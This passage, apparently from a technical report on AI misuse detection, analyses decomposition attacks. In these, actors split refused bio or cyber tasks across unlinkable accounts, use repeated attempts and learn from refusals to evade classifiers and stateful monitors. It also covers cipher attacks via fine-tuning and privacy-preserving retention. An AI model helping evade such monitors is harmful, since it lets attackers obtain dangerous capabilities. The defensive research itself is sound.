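An attacker who put the biology questions directly to GPT-5 got 1.3 percent right, compared with 50.6 percent using decomposed requests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose from 3.0 to 46.0 percent. The uplift is smaller than these increases because the weak model can guess answers to multiple-choice questions. If it scores 25 percent, which is chance with four options, the uplift from GPT-5 is about 26 points. The test also had only 50 questions, and a different 50 could easily move a score near 50 percent by 7 points.

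The researchers tested whether classifiers could distinguish parts of the refused BSD questions from parts of ordinary WMDP questions. Both sets cover similar subjects, so this is a much fairer test than mixing attacks with unrelated requests, such as those for recipes. Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.60 on single requests, only slightly better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76.

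The stateful defence judges users instead of single requests. It keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a language model reads them together. In tests on users with 10 to 400 earlier requests, this raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B, so the more capable model made better use of the history. But false positives rose considerably for every classifier when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

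BSD assumes that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. Its results therefore apply to a group of accounts that the provider has already linked correctly, and a provider has to test separately how well it links accounts.

### Estimating the campaigns nobody found

Planted campaigns give the most direct estimate of recall. If a detector catches 24 of 30, its estimated recall is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 61 to 92 percent. Reviewers should not know which alarms come from planted campaigns, or they may examine those more carefully than usual. The main weakness is that staff can only plant campaigns they have thought of.

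A provider can check the recall it measured on planted campaigns against real campaigns that come to light later. It may hear of one from another company, the police or a victim, and can then look up whether its detector raised an alarm at the time, if it has kept old scores and alarms. If the detector flagged only 3 of the last 12 such campaigns, the provider should doubt that a recall of 80 percent on planted campaigns holds for real ones. Even this check probably overstates recall, because a campaign that outsiders notice is likely to be larger or clumsier than one nobody notices.

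The overlap between two detectors gives another estimate. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. If one detector finds n₁ real campaigns, another finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the total number is approximately

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a detector based on account links finds 20 campaigns in a year, a detector based on content finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The link-based detector found 10 of the content-based detector's 15, so its recall is about 67 percent. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two detectors found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered.

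This works only if the detectors are independent, meaning that campaigns caught by one are no more likely than the rest to be caught by the second. In practice, large and careless campaigns are easier for both to catch. Suppose there were also 30 small, patient campaigns that neither detector could find. The lists would be the same, but the true total would be 60 and the link-based detector's recall would be 33 percent. The estimate of five undiscovered campaigns is therefore better treated as a minimum.

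### How many benign cases are enough

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 100 clean cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3 percent. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean cases, and more if there are any false alarms.

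| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

Requests from the same customer are not independent cases. Suppose a test uses 3,000 benign requests, 100 from each of 30 customers, and errors on the same customer's requests have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, each customer's 100 requests count as about nine independent ones, and the whole test counts as about 275. If the detector raises no false alarms, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is then roughly 1.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Adding customers would lower that bound far more than adding requests from the same 30.

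### A test plan for the invented provider

Suppose the provider has built a detector that combines account links, weighted counts and clusters, and wants to know whether it can find campaigns like B. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the targets. The detector may raise at most 60 false alarms a month, since the two reviewers can handle 150 cases and have other detectors to serve. It may flag at most 1 percent of customers with matched benign requests. It should stop at least half of the planted campaigns before the actor has every part of the task.
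2. Set aside three months of traffic. The team builds the detector on the first month and sets its thresholds on the second. Nobody looks at the third until the final test.
3. Find 1,000 honest customers whose requests match parts of the planted tasks, such as security firms and toxicology laboratories. By the same calculation as in the table, the detector can flag no more than four of them in the test month if the upper bound is to stay below 1 percent.
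4. Write ten campaigns for each of 12 kinds of misuse. Six kinds are for building, two for setting thresholds and four for the final test. The campaigns should range from 20 to 500 accounts, use old accounts as well as new ones, and come from several writers. All answers stay inside the company.
5. Freeze the detector and add the 40 test campaigns to the third month one at a time. If all 40 were as large as campaign B and ran together, they would make up 0.2 percent of traffic instead of 0.005 percent, and the test would be unrealistically easy for any method that looks for changes in the total.
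6. Run the detector on live traffic for another month without letting it block anyone, while testers try to get past it. Stored traffic cannot show how an actor would react to a refusal.

Testing for campaign A costs more because the provider has to train a model for every planted job. At $120 a job, the average in the auditing-agent study, ten campaigns of 40 jobs each would cost $48,000. If the detector caught eight of the ten, the confidence interval for its recall would still run from about 44 to 97 percent.

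Suppose the test on the third month gives these results for campaigns like B:

| Kind of misuse | Campaigns caught | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 of 10 | 9 |
| Second | 9 of 10 | 7 |
| Third | 6 of 10 | 4 |
| Fourth | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Total | 26 of 40 | 20 |

The overall recall is 65 percent. The confidence interval would be about 48 to 79 percent if the campaigns were independent, but they are not, because results differ so much between kinds of misuse. The provider cannot assume 65 percent recall on a new kind, because the detector might do as badly as it did on the fourth kind. The detector stopped 20 of the 40 campaigns, which just meets the target of half, but the true share could be as low as 34 percent.

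Apart from the planted campaigns, the detector raises 45 alarms during the month. Reviewers find that three are real campaigns nobody knew about and 42 are false, which is within the limit of 60. Nine of the false alarms fall on the 1,000 matched customers. That is a rate of 0.9 percent, but its upper bound is about 1.6 percent, so the detector misses the target for this group. The 0.9 percent rate is also about 270 times the rate for everyone else.

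If the team now raised the threshold until only four matched customers remained above it, the detector's pass would be worthless, because the team would have fitted the threshold to those 1,000 customers. A revised version needs to be tested on a new month of traffic, new matched customers and kinds of misuse that the team has not yet used. Until then, the team can use the detector to choose cases for human review.

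## What cannot be detected when accounts cannot be linked

Better testing can fix a badly built detector, but some campaigns escape because the provider's logs lack the information needed to recognise them. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues analysed attacks in which an actor splits a request into parts, sends them from accounts the provider cannot link, and combines the answers elsewhere. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the provider can stop such attacks only by also refusing many honest customers. They then tested ten policies on 91 tasks, and none stopped the attacks while keeping refusals of honest customers within set limits.

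### Two identical logs

Suppose a harmful task has three parts, and three accounts each ask for a different part on the same afternoon. A single actor might run all three accounts and combine the answers to complete the task. Or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each have an ordinary reason to ask and never see the others' answers. In both cases, the API provider sees the same text, times, network addresses and account details.

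Any rule based on the log must produce the same decisions in both worlds, because the log is the same in both. If the rule blocks any of the three requests, it stops the attack in one world but turns away an honest customer in the other. If it allows all three, every honest customer is served, but the attack succeeds. Randomizing the rule does not help, because the same random draw leads to the same decision in both worlds.

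Analyzing the log further does not help either. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to anything the provider computes from the requests, including embeddings, classifier scores, draft answers and the model's hidden states. To tell the two worlds apart, the provider needs information from elsewhere, such as a verified identity or a record of what somebody did with an answer.

This argument shows only that the log is compatible with both worlds, and one of them could still be far more likely. If three new accounts ask for the three parts of an unusual task within ten minutes, a single actor may be a much better explanation than coincidence, and a provider can act on probabilities. Sun and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption to calculate how much protection is possible. They assume that, given everything the provider can see, the actor's request is equally likely to be any of the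 requests for the same part, and they call this role exchangeability.

### What it costs to block an attack

If role exchangeability holds and the actor gets one attempt at each part, no rule can push attack success below

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider blocks during a campaign. D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The actor needs every part of a harmful task, so the provider can stop the task by blocking only the part with the fewest matched benign requests. D is the sum of these smallest counts over all the tasks the provider wants to prevent.

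Suppose the provider protects a task that has three parts, and honest customers send 40, 25 and 10 requests for them, so D is 10. The actor also requests each part once, so the provider receives 11 requests for the rarest part and cannot tell which is the actor's. Blocking all 11 stops the attack but also turns away 10 honest requests. Blocking two of the 11 at random has a 2 in 11 chance of stopping the attack and turns away about 1.8 honest requests on average. This matches the formula, which gives the attack a 1 − 1.8/10 = 0.82 chance of success, or about 9 in 11.

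Honest customers send a total of 75 requests for the three parts. If the provider may block at most 1 percent of these, B is 0.75 and attack success cannot fall below 92.5 percent. To bring it to zero, the provider would have to block 10 of the 75, or about 13 percent. A better classifier would not change these figures, because the calculation already assumes the provider recognises every part perfectly.

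### Why familiar customers make defence possible

The calculation changes if the provider can recognise honest customers. Suppose one security company sends all ten honest requests for the rarest part from an account it has used for years, while the actor's request comes from an account the provider has never seen. The provider can now tell the requests apart, so it can allow the company and block the newcomer. It would turn away only the honest customers it does not know yet.

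In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.54 percent of matched benign requests if every honest customer appeared under a new account, but only about 0.80 percent of the same requests if one stable account sent all the honest requests for a given part. The researchers also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes, with a rule that blocked unfamiliar accounts and a limit of 1 percent. Median attack success was 80 percent, and nine in ten groupings fell between 36 and 91 percent.

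No public data shows which grouping is realistic, but a provider can measure it on its own traffic. If 980 of every 1,000 honest requests for a part come from accounts with a suitable history, blocking the rest would turn away 2 percent of honest requests for that part. All of these would come from newcomers, such as a student or a start-up in its first week.

### Why repeated attempts remove the advantage

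A refused customer can usually try again, so a block that stops most attempts may still not prevent the customer from completing a task. Suppose a task has three parts, and each attempt at a part has an independent 20 percent chance of getting through. A customer who tries each part once completes the task less than 1 percent of the time. With up to five attempts at each part, the figure is 30 percent, and with up to 20 it is 97 percent.

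Honest customers try again too, and each new refusal counts against the provider's limit. If everyone can make up to R attempts, the minimum becomes

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]))

where β is the share of matched benign requests that the provider blocks, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every attack with one attempt. In the favourable case, with one stable account for each part, d is about 0.80 percent. A 1 percent limit then allows the provider to stop every single-attempt attack, but the minimum rises to 37 percent with two attempts and 92 percent with sixteen.

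Part of this rise occurs because the formula counts every refusal, so an honest customer who is refused five times counts five times. If each such customer counts once, R drops out and the minimum no longer depends on the number of attempts. The rule that achieves this minimum refuses the chosen part every time, so the provider must recognise that part in any wording.

Refusals also help the attacker more than the provider, because the attacker learns what gets through while the provider cannot tell whether it stopped an attacker or an honest customer. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, median attack success was 47.2 percent for an attacker who never adapted and 99.4 percent for one who learned from refusals.

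### The experiment

Sun and colleagues screened 491 synthetic cyber programming tasks. They kept the 262 that commercial models refused outright, that a weaker model run by the attacker could not do alone, and that could be completed by combining the commercial service's answers to the separate parts. The main dataset contains the 91 of these tasks for which every part had at least ten matched benign requests, giving 365 parts and 11,393 matched requests. Another 1.5 million requests, mostly from real ChatGPT conversations, represented unrelated traffic.

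Each policy could block at most 1 percent of matched benign requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. The ten policies included doing nothing and a privileged policy that knew exactly which part each request would provide. The researchers set thresholds on separate data, then tested the policies on 20 families of tasks like those used in development and on 11 new families. These are the results with one attempt, in percent:

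| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Brown and colleagues' monitor, adapted | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
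| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Model judging requests against a task list | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Ledger of neutral summaries | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Perfect knowledge of every part | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

All ten policies stayed within the limit for unrelated traffic. The best policy within both limits let 97.6 percent of attacks succeed on similar tasks and 99.0 percent on new ones. The running summary stopped nearly every attack on new tasks, but only by refusing almost two thirds of the honest customers who asked for the same things. Even when the researchers chose thresholds with hindsight on the new tasks, the best policy at the 1 percent limit let 96 percent of attacks through, so poor thresholds were not the main reason the policies failed.

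The benchmark can show when a defence succeeds. In a separate test on similar tasks, the policy that matched requests to known parts stopped every attack at the control levels where it met the limits, but one further attempt raised attack success to 99 percent.

Five of the eight scoring methods recognised what a request was for, separating the parts of harmful tasks from unrelated traffic with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99. Several methods were close to guessing when separating the attacker's requests from matched benign ones, with scores between 0.49 and 0.54. They had scored almost perfectly on this test until the researchers deleted the identical 162 characters that began every matched request. By contrast, a reference policy that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing any honest customer.

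The zeros for the two leading monitors are weaker evidence against their designs than they look. Calibration left both with thresholds that blocked nothing. The tested version of Brown and colleagues' monitor reviewed clusters with a model of only 2 billion parameters, whereas the original used GPT-4.1 mini. TwinGate's encoders received only the first 64 tokens (word fragments) of each request, less than 5 percent of a typical one. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate recognised the parts of harmful tasks moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but it still blocked nothing within the limits.

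TwinGate did far better when Sun and colleagues introduced it, but they did not match the benign requests in their test to the parts of the harmful goals. A request's history can still help, despite the August result. It helped Pramod and colleagues' monitors, but those monitors could read the whole conversation, so the requests were already linked.

The 1 percent limit is also a choice. In one test, matched requests made up 0.061 percent of benign traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would block only about 0.016 percent of all benign requests. Sun and colleagues warn that counting this way can make a policy's burden on users look smaller than it is. At the invented provider, this policy would mean roughly 15,500 refusals a day, all to people with a legitimate use for the answer. I think that is too many if the refused answers are ordinary programming help, but it could be reasonable if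 they concern a necessary part of a biological weapon.

### When the assumptions fail

The result holds only if ordinary users request every part of the task. If nobody else needs one of the parts, the provider can block it without affecting honest customers. The experiment cannot show how often tasks have such a part, because language models wrote the matched benign requests and the researchers kept only tasks with plenty of them. When each of the attacker's requests had only one benign match, the running summary held attack success to about 40 percent on the first attempt, but success rose to 84 percent by the fifth. For each dangerous task, a provider's specialists should therefore look for the necessary part that honest customers request least.

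The task must also split into parts that can be solved separately and then combined. Of the 491 tasks screened, 229 were excluded because the separate answers did not work or did not fit together. Brown and colleagues found something similar with harder security exercises, where a weak model that could solve none of them alone solved 37 to 40 percent by dividing the work among stronger models. Some work also leaves evidence that could link the accounts, because each step builds on the last. The ScopeCreep operator changed accounts after every conversation but kept improving the same malware, so later requests probably shared code with earlier ones.

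Finally, new identities have to be cheap and leave no common trace. Many services supply them. The summary of *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a count of over 10,800 relay servers that hide users' identities, although the headline gives the larger number. The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI reports that distillation campaigns automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them, so it is realistic to assume repeated attempts.

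But running many accounts by hand is expensive, and actors who automate it tend to reuse their tools. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes fraudsters who attached stolen credit cards to false accounts on a commercial platform. A general signal for disguised devices, unrelated to payments, closely tracked the attack. The paper attributes such traces to attackers' need to save money.

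The large distillation campaigns clearly do not meet the assumptions. Anthropic could recognise the February campaigns by their repeated prompts and shared payment methods, and OpenAI found a common pattern in July's prompts. The espionage group of 2025 worked long and fast enough for Anthropic to notice. These actors needed many answers or many steps, so they repeated themselves in ways the provider could link.

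Designers of detectors describe much the same limit. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps when the parts of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* limits its method to persistent, linkable identities and excludes disposable ones. A task that needs only a few dozen answers fits Sun and colleagues' assumptions much better than any published campaign does. If such attempts have succeeded, providers would probably not know about them.

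### How far this applies to fine-tuning

An actor who uses decomposed requests combines the answers out of the provider's sight, whereas fine-tuning combines the training examples on the provider's own machines. Dividing those examples among several accounts only produces several separate models. Two customers who upload the same file with the same settings get essentially the same model, and whether it still refuses harmful requests does not depend on who they are.

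The provider therefore has evidence about the fine-tuned model before anyone can use it. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent used that evidence and still missed many adversarial jobs, partly because some models behave harmfully only when a tester asks in a particular way. Finding the right way to ask is difficult, but a better auditor can do it more often. If a log would be the same no matter who combined a set of answers, however, no auditor can use it to find out who did.

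*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests whether probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, can detect harmful requests written in a code that a customer has taught the tuned model. The probes reached over 99 percent accuracy, even on codes absent from their training, with low to moderate false positive rates. The main evaluation covered seven harmful and six benign fine-tuned models, and the researchers did not test tuned models that hide information in harmless-looking answers. Probes can work here because the tuned model is processing something harmful, but when an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, the model does the same work for the attacker as for an honest customer.

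Some of the problem remains. A provider still cannot infer intent from training files, so if it withholds every weakened model, it also withholds models from customers who weakened theirs by accident. Repeated attempts also help the actor in campaign A, although each one requires another training job. If a customer sends decomposed requests to a tuned model that still refuses harmful ones, the provider faces the original problem again.

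### Ways out

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs either more information or some control over what people can do. The most direct remedy is to link accounts reliably, so that all of one actor's requests count together. Douceur's work on false identities suggests that a central authority could issue one credential per person, but people would have to trust it with sensitive information. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes leaving that information with a government that already holds it and giving websites a limited number of anonymous tokens. This would limit how many identities one person can use, but websites couldn't link a person's sessions because they would get no lasting pseudonym. The paper also mentions SyRA, which gives each person one pseudonym per service and would therefore suit a stateful monitor better.

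A provider can also make new identities expensive. At $50 each, campaign B's 500 accounts would cost $25,000. A task with three parts and five attempts at each would need at most 15 accounts, which would cost $750. A price therefore deters large campaigns and long series of attempts more than small ones. It does not deter attackers who pay with other people's money. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, the distillation campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys.

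The remaining option is to control how customers use the answers. For some tasks, the provider could run code in a closed environment and return only the result, so the actor has less to combine. It could also restrict the most dangerous subjects to organisations approved for a stated purpose. Approval would give the provider the known, recurring customers that make defence possible, because honest specialists would have to identify themselves. It would also make access harder for independent researchers and students.

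## Protecting the privacy of ordinary customers

A provider that filters requests one at a time can discard each request once the model has answered. To detect attempts spread across accounts, it must keep more data, most of it from people who have done nothing wrong. Campaign B uses 500 of the invented provider's 1 million accounts, so the provider examines 1,999 other accounts for each one in the campaign.

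A monitor can only compare requests that are still stored, so the provider has to keep records for longer. If an actor uses six new accounts a day, a week of records covers only 42 of the 180 accounts used in a month. The provider also has to compare unrelated customers' texts with each other, so a lawyer's draft or a patient's question becomes part of the baseline for judging other customers. Linking accounts relies on identity data, such as card details, network addresses and login times, which customers mostly provided in order to pay and log in.

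### What providers keep

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if required by law or needed to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention (ZDR), which leaves their content out of these logs. The exclusion covers content, so a provider offering such terms could still count requests and compare payment details. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review for all customers, including those with ZDR.

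OpenAI does not offer zero data retention (ZDR) for fine-tuning jobs. It stores the data from these jobs until the customer deletes it, which normally leaves time to fingerprint every training file.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar default of deletion within 30 days for its API. If a classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The two-year rule applies even to customers with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. A request that scores just below the flagging threshold gets no extension and can be deleted after a month, although it may be the kind of evidence that a slow campaign leaves.

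Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, to be retained for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the 5.2 versions added in November. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can only be seen across many requests, such as repeated small variations on a prompt, or espionage and extortion campaigns. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

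Customers who reach these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud leave their records there instead of with Anthropic. An actor who uses both clouds and also goes to Anthropic directly would therefore leave three separate sets of records.

According to Google's 2025 documentation, it kept prompts and outputs from the paid Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse, while on Google Cloud's enterprise platform it ran automated checks and logged prompts for investigation if the checks found something suspicious. Enterprise customers who wanted zero retention had to turn off caching and apply for an exemption from that logging.

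| Arrangement | Text kept | What abuse monitoring can use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None, apart from flagged images | Automated checks on each interaction |
| Anthropic, default | Up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Retained text, and scores for up to seven years if flagged |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Patterns across a month of requests |
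| Anthropic, older ZDR terms | None, or up to two years if flagged | Live classifiers |
| Google, paid Gemini API (2025) | 55 days | Prompts and outputs |

### The argument over retention

Anthropic expected the new retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. In the report, the company also called retention essential for detecting coordinated attacks. This is the safety teams' main argument for retention, and the evidence on decomposed requests supports it.

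Large customers mostly accepted that reasoning, at least in Anthropic's account of its talks with more than 100 of them. They objected to who would hold the data. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and every new company that stores their data means new contracts and notices to their own customers. They also wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. (The account comes from Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announces a product, so it is unlikely to feature the customers who were still unhappy.)

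In the thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, posted by lebovic, the commenter pseudosavant pointed out that Anthropic had promised to delete data after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The commenter added that with a coding agent, the retained traffic amounts to a developer's entire codebase.

Privacy advocates also object that a system built to search private content for one purpose can later search it for another, a problem that better storage does not solve. They made this case against Apple in 2021, when the company planned to check photographs on customers' phones against a list of known child abuse images. Apple's design would have revealed nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues replied in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that whoever controls the list decides what the system looks for. Apple dropped the plan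 in 2022. Unlike Apple, an AI provider has to process the text anyway to answer the request, but its customers also have no easy way to check what its classifiers look for.

### Leaving the records with the customer

Both companies have since moved towards a compromise in which customers keep the records and the provider's software searches them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about two weeks later.

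Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, describes how OpenAI checks interactions without keeping copies of them. If a classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and stores them in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record. If automated review later finds a problem, OpenAI's staff see the alert's category and severity but not the text.

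Storing only some requests protects privacy better than storing all of them, but it may leave gaps in the history that a stateful monitor needs. The parts of a decomposed request look ordinary, so a classifier will flag few of them and the system will depend on the sample. OpenAI's actual sampling rate is unknown, but at 1 percent, an account that sends ten requests a day would leave about one record every ten days.

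Anthropic's version analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials, and sends the flags directly to the customer. This works well if a thief is using a bank's API key, because the bank wants to know, but if the customer is the attacker, the flag alerts the attacker. Anthropic's live classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic, and both companies restrict zero retention to approved customers, so a newly opened throwaway account is unlikely to qualify. The more realistic risks are stolen keys and approved resellers whose clients Anthropic does not know.

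Storing each customer's data separately also makes it harder to compare one customer's requests with another's. To find a pattern across 500 customers, the provider needs either access to all 500 stores or a shared index of data that reveals less than the text of the requests.

### Keeping fingerprints instead of text

The simplest option is to keep only a fingerprint of each request, such as a template hash or a MinHash signature. The hypothetical provider could compute a 16-byte fingerprint for each of its 100 million daily requests as it answers them, then delete the text. A month of fingerprints would take up 48 GB.

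Plain hashes give weak protection because people can guess prompts. Anyone with the hashes could hash a million likely prompts and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but the provider still can while it has the key. If the provider destroys each key after, say, 60 days, nobody can test guesses against the old hashes, but the provider also can't compare them with newer ones.

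A provider that deletes prompts but keeps their embeddings still has much of the content, and should protect the embeddings as carefully as the prompts. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct texts from their embeddings, and it recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly.

Fingerprints also limit what an investigator can do. They can show that 500 accounts sent the same template, but not whether it was an attack or a tutorial exercise. The provider can't run an improved classifier on them, and a customer who appeals a ban has no text to cite. Fingerprints are most useful for deciding where to look while the provider still has recent text to read.

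### Summaries with a minimum group size

*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to learn what people use its models for without having staff read their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. Clio then embeds the summaries and groups similar ones, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Staff see a description such as "help with debugging web applications" and the size of the group.

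In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing. The checks for private details also performed well. But both the summaries and the checks rely on language models following instructions, so Clio cannot mathematically guarantee privacy.

In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing text to manipulate search engine rankings. Single-account checks miss this type of activity because only the pattern across accounts breaks the rules, not any single conversation. Anthropic removed the network. It also used Clio to find where existing classifiers were wrongly flagging people, including job seekers pasting in their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic later credited Clio, along with other methods, in its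 March 2025 report on misuse, and has used it for published studies of how people use AI at work.

Anthropic says in its help pages that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual customer's behaviour. This can be confusing, because it is true only of Clio's use for general statistics. For safety work, Anthropic allows authorised staff to go further, since they must identify the accounts in a network to remove it. It also runs Clio on some API traffic for this work, though not on that of customers with zero retention. The minimum group size therefore protects people only until the provider becomes suspicious, after which they depend on access controls.

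### Adding noise

Differential privacy gives the guarantee that Clio lacks. A provider adds random noise to a result so that including or removing any one account changes the probability of each possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether a particular account contributed.

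If each account adds noise to its answers before reporting them, nobody has to be trusted with the true answers. The best-known system of this kind is Google's RAPPOR, from a 2014 paper by Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova. Google used it in Chrome to learn, for example, which home pages were common, because malicious software often changes them. Each browser encoded its answer as a string of bits and flipped some of them at random.

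Suppose the invented provider wants to know how many of its 1 million accounts sent a certain pattern today. Each account reports yes or no, telling the truth with probability p = e/(1 + e), about 73 percent, and the opposite with probability q, about 27 percent. The ratio p/q is e, which satisfies ε = 1. If Y accounts report yes, the estimate of the true number is

(Y − nq) / (p − q)

where n is the number of accounts. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

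√(npq) / (p − q) ≈ 443 / 0.462 ≈ 960

Campaign B's 500 accounts would raise the expected number of yes reports by only 231, while the total varies by about 443 by chance, so nobody could tell from the total whether the campaign was active that day.

Checking many patterns makes campaigns harder to detect. With 10 million patterns, the alarm threshold has to be about 5.2 standard errors to limit false alarms to around one, so a campaign would need roughly 5,000 accounts to stand out. RAPPOR gives a similar rule of thumb that n reports can reveal at most about √n/10 different strings. For 1 million accounts, that is 100 strings, each shared by about 1 percent of accounts. Raising ε to 4 reduces the standard error to about 138, which is enough to notice campaign B if the provider is already checking that one pattern. But an account's report is then up to 55 times as likely under one true answer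 as under the other, so it gives the customer little privacy.

The alternative is to collect the true answers, count them and add noise only to the total. One account changes the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the usual Laplace noise gives a standard error of √2, or about 1.4. Campaign B's count would be reported as 500, give or take a few.

That figure covers one pattern. If an account can contribute to ten patterns a day and ε = 1 has to cover all ten, the standard error rises to about 14, which is still tiny compared with 500. The provider also has to avoid publishing a pattern that only one account sent, because the text alone could identify its author. It can do this by releasing only patterns whose noisy count passes a threshold. To keep the chance of revealing a single account's pattern below one in 100 million, the threshold has to be about 200 accounts. (The guarantee also weakens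 with repetition, since thirty daily releases at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 30 for someone who is active every day.)

Adding noise once is the better choice where customers already trust the provider with their text, because it is much more accurate. It protects customers from analysts, curious staff and leaks of the statistics, but not from the provider itself or anyone who steals the underlying records. The noise also deliberately hides which accounts are behind a pattern, so an alarm has to lead to a second, controlled step in which a reviewer opens the relevant records.

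### Counting without a trusted party

Cryptography can remove some of that trust without adding so much noise. *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters*, by Boneh, Boyle and colleagues (2021), uses two servers run by separate organisations. Each participant splits a private string into two coded halves and sends one to each server. Neither server can read the string from its half alone, but together they can count how many strings begin with 0 and how many with 1. They drop beginnings that too few participants share, extend the rest by one digit and count again, until only the common strings remain. Privacy holds as long as at least one organisation is honest.

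In a test with servers on opposite sides of the US, this method took 54 minutes to find the 200 most common strings among 400,000. The paper estimates that with 20 machines per server, it could handle 10 million participants in a little over an hour. That is fast enough for a daily count at the invented provider, but not for live monitoring.

STAR, which Davidson, Snyder and colleagues presented in 2022, is simpler and cheaper to run. It reveals a value only after at least k participants have reported it. Each participant encrypts the value and sends it with one share of the key. With k = 2, the key can be thought of as the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each share as one point on that line. Nobody can learn anything about where the line crosses from one point, but two points determine it. For larger k, STAR uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Participants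 derive the curve from the value itself, so everyone with the same value uses the same curve without coordinating.

If values are easy to guess, a server could derive the secret-sharing curve for each guess, so STAR has participants get extra randomness from a separate server. The researchers found STAR 1,773 times faster than the previous state of the art, but the collecting server learns more because it can tell which hidden reports match. For example, it might see that 40 accounts share a value without knowing what the value is.

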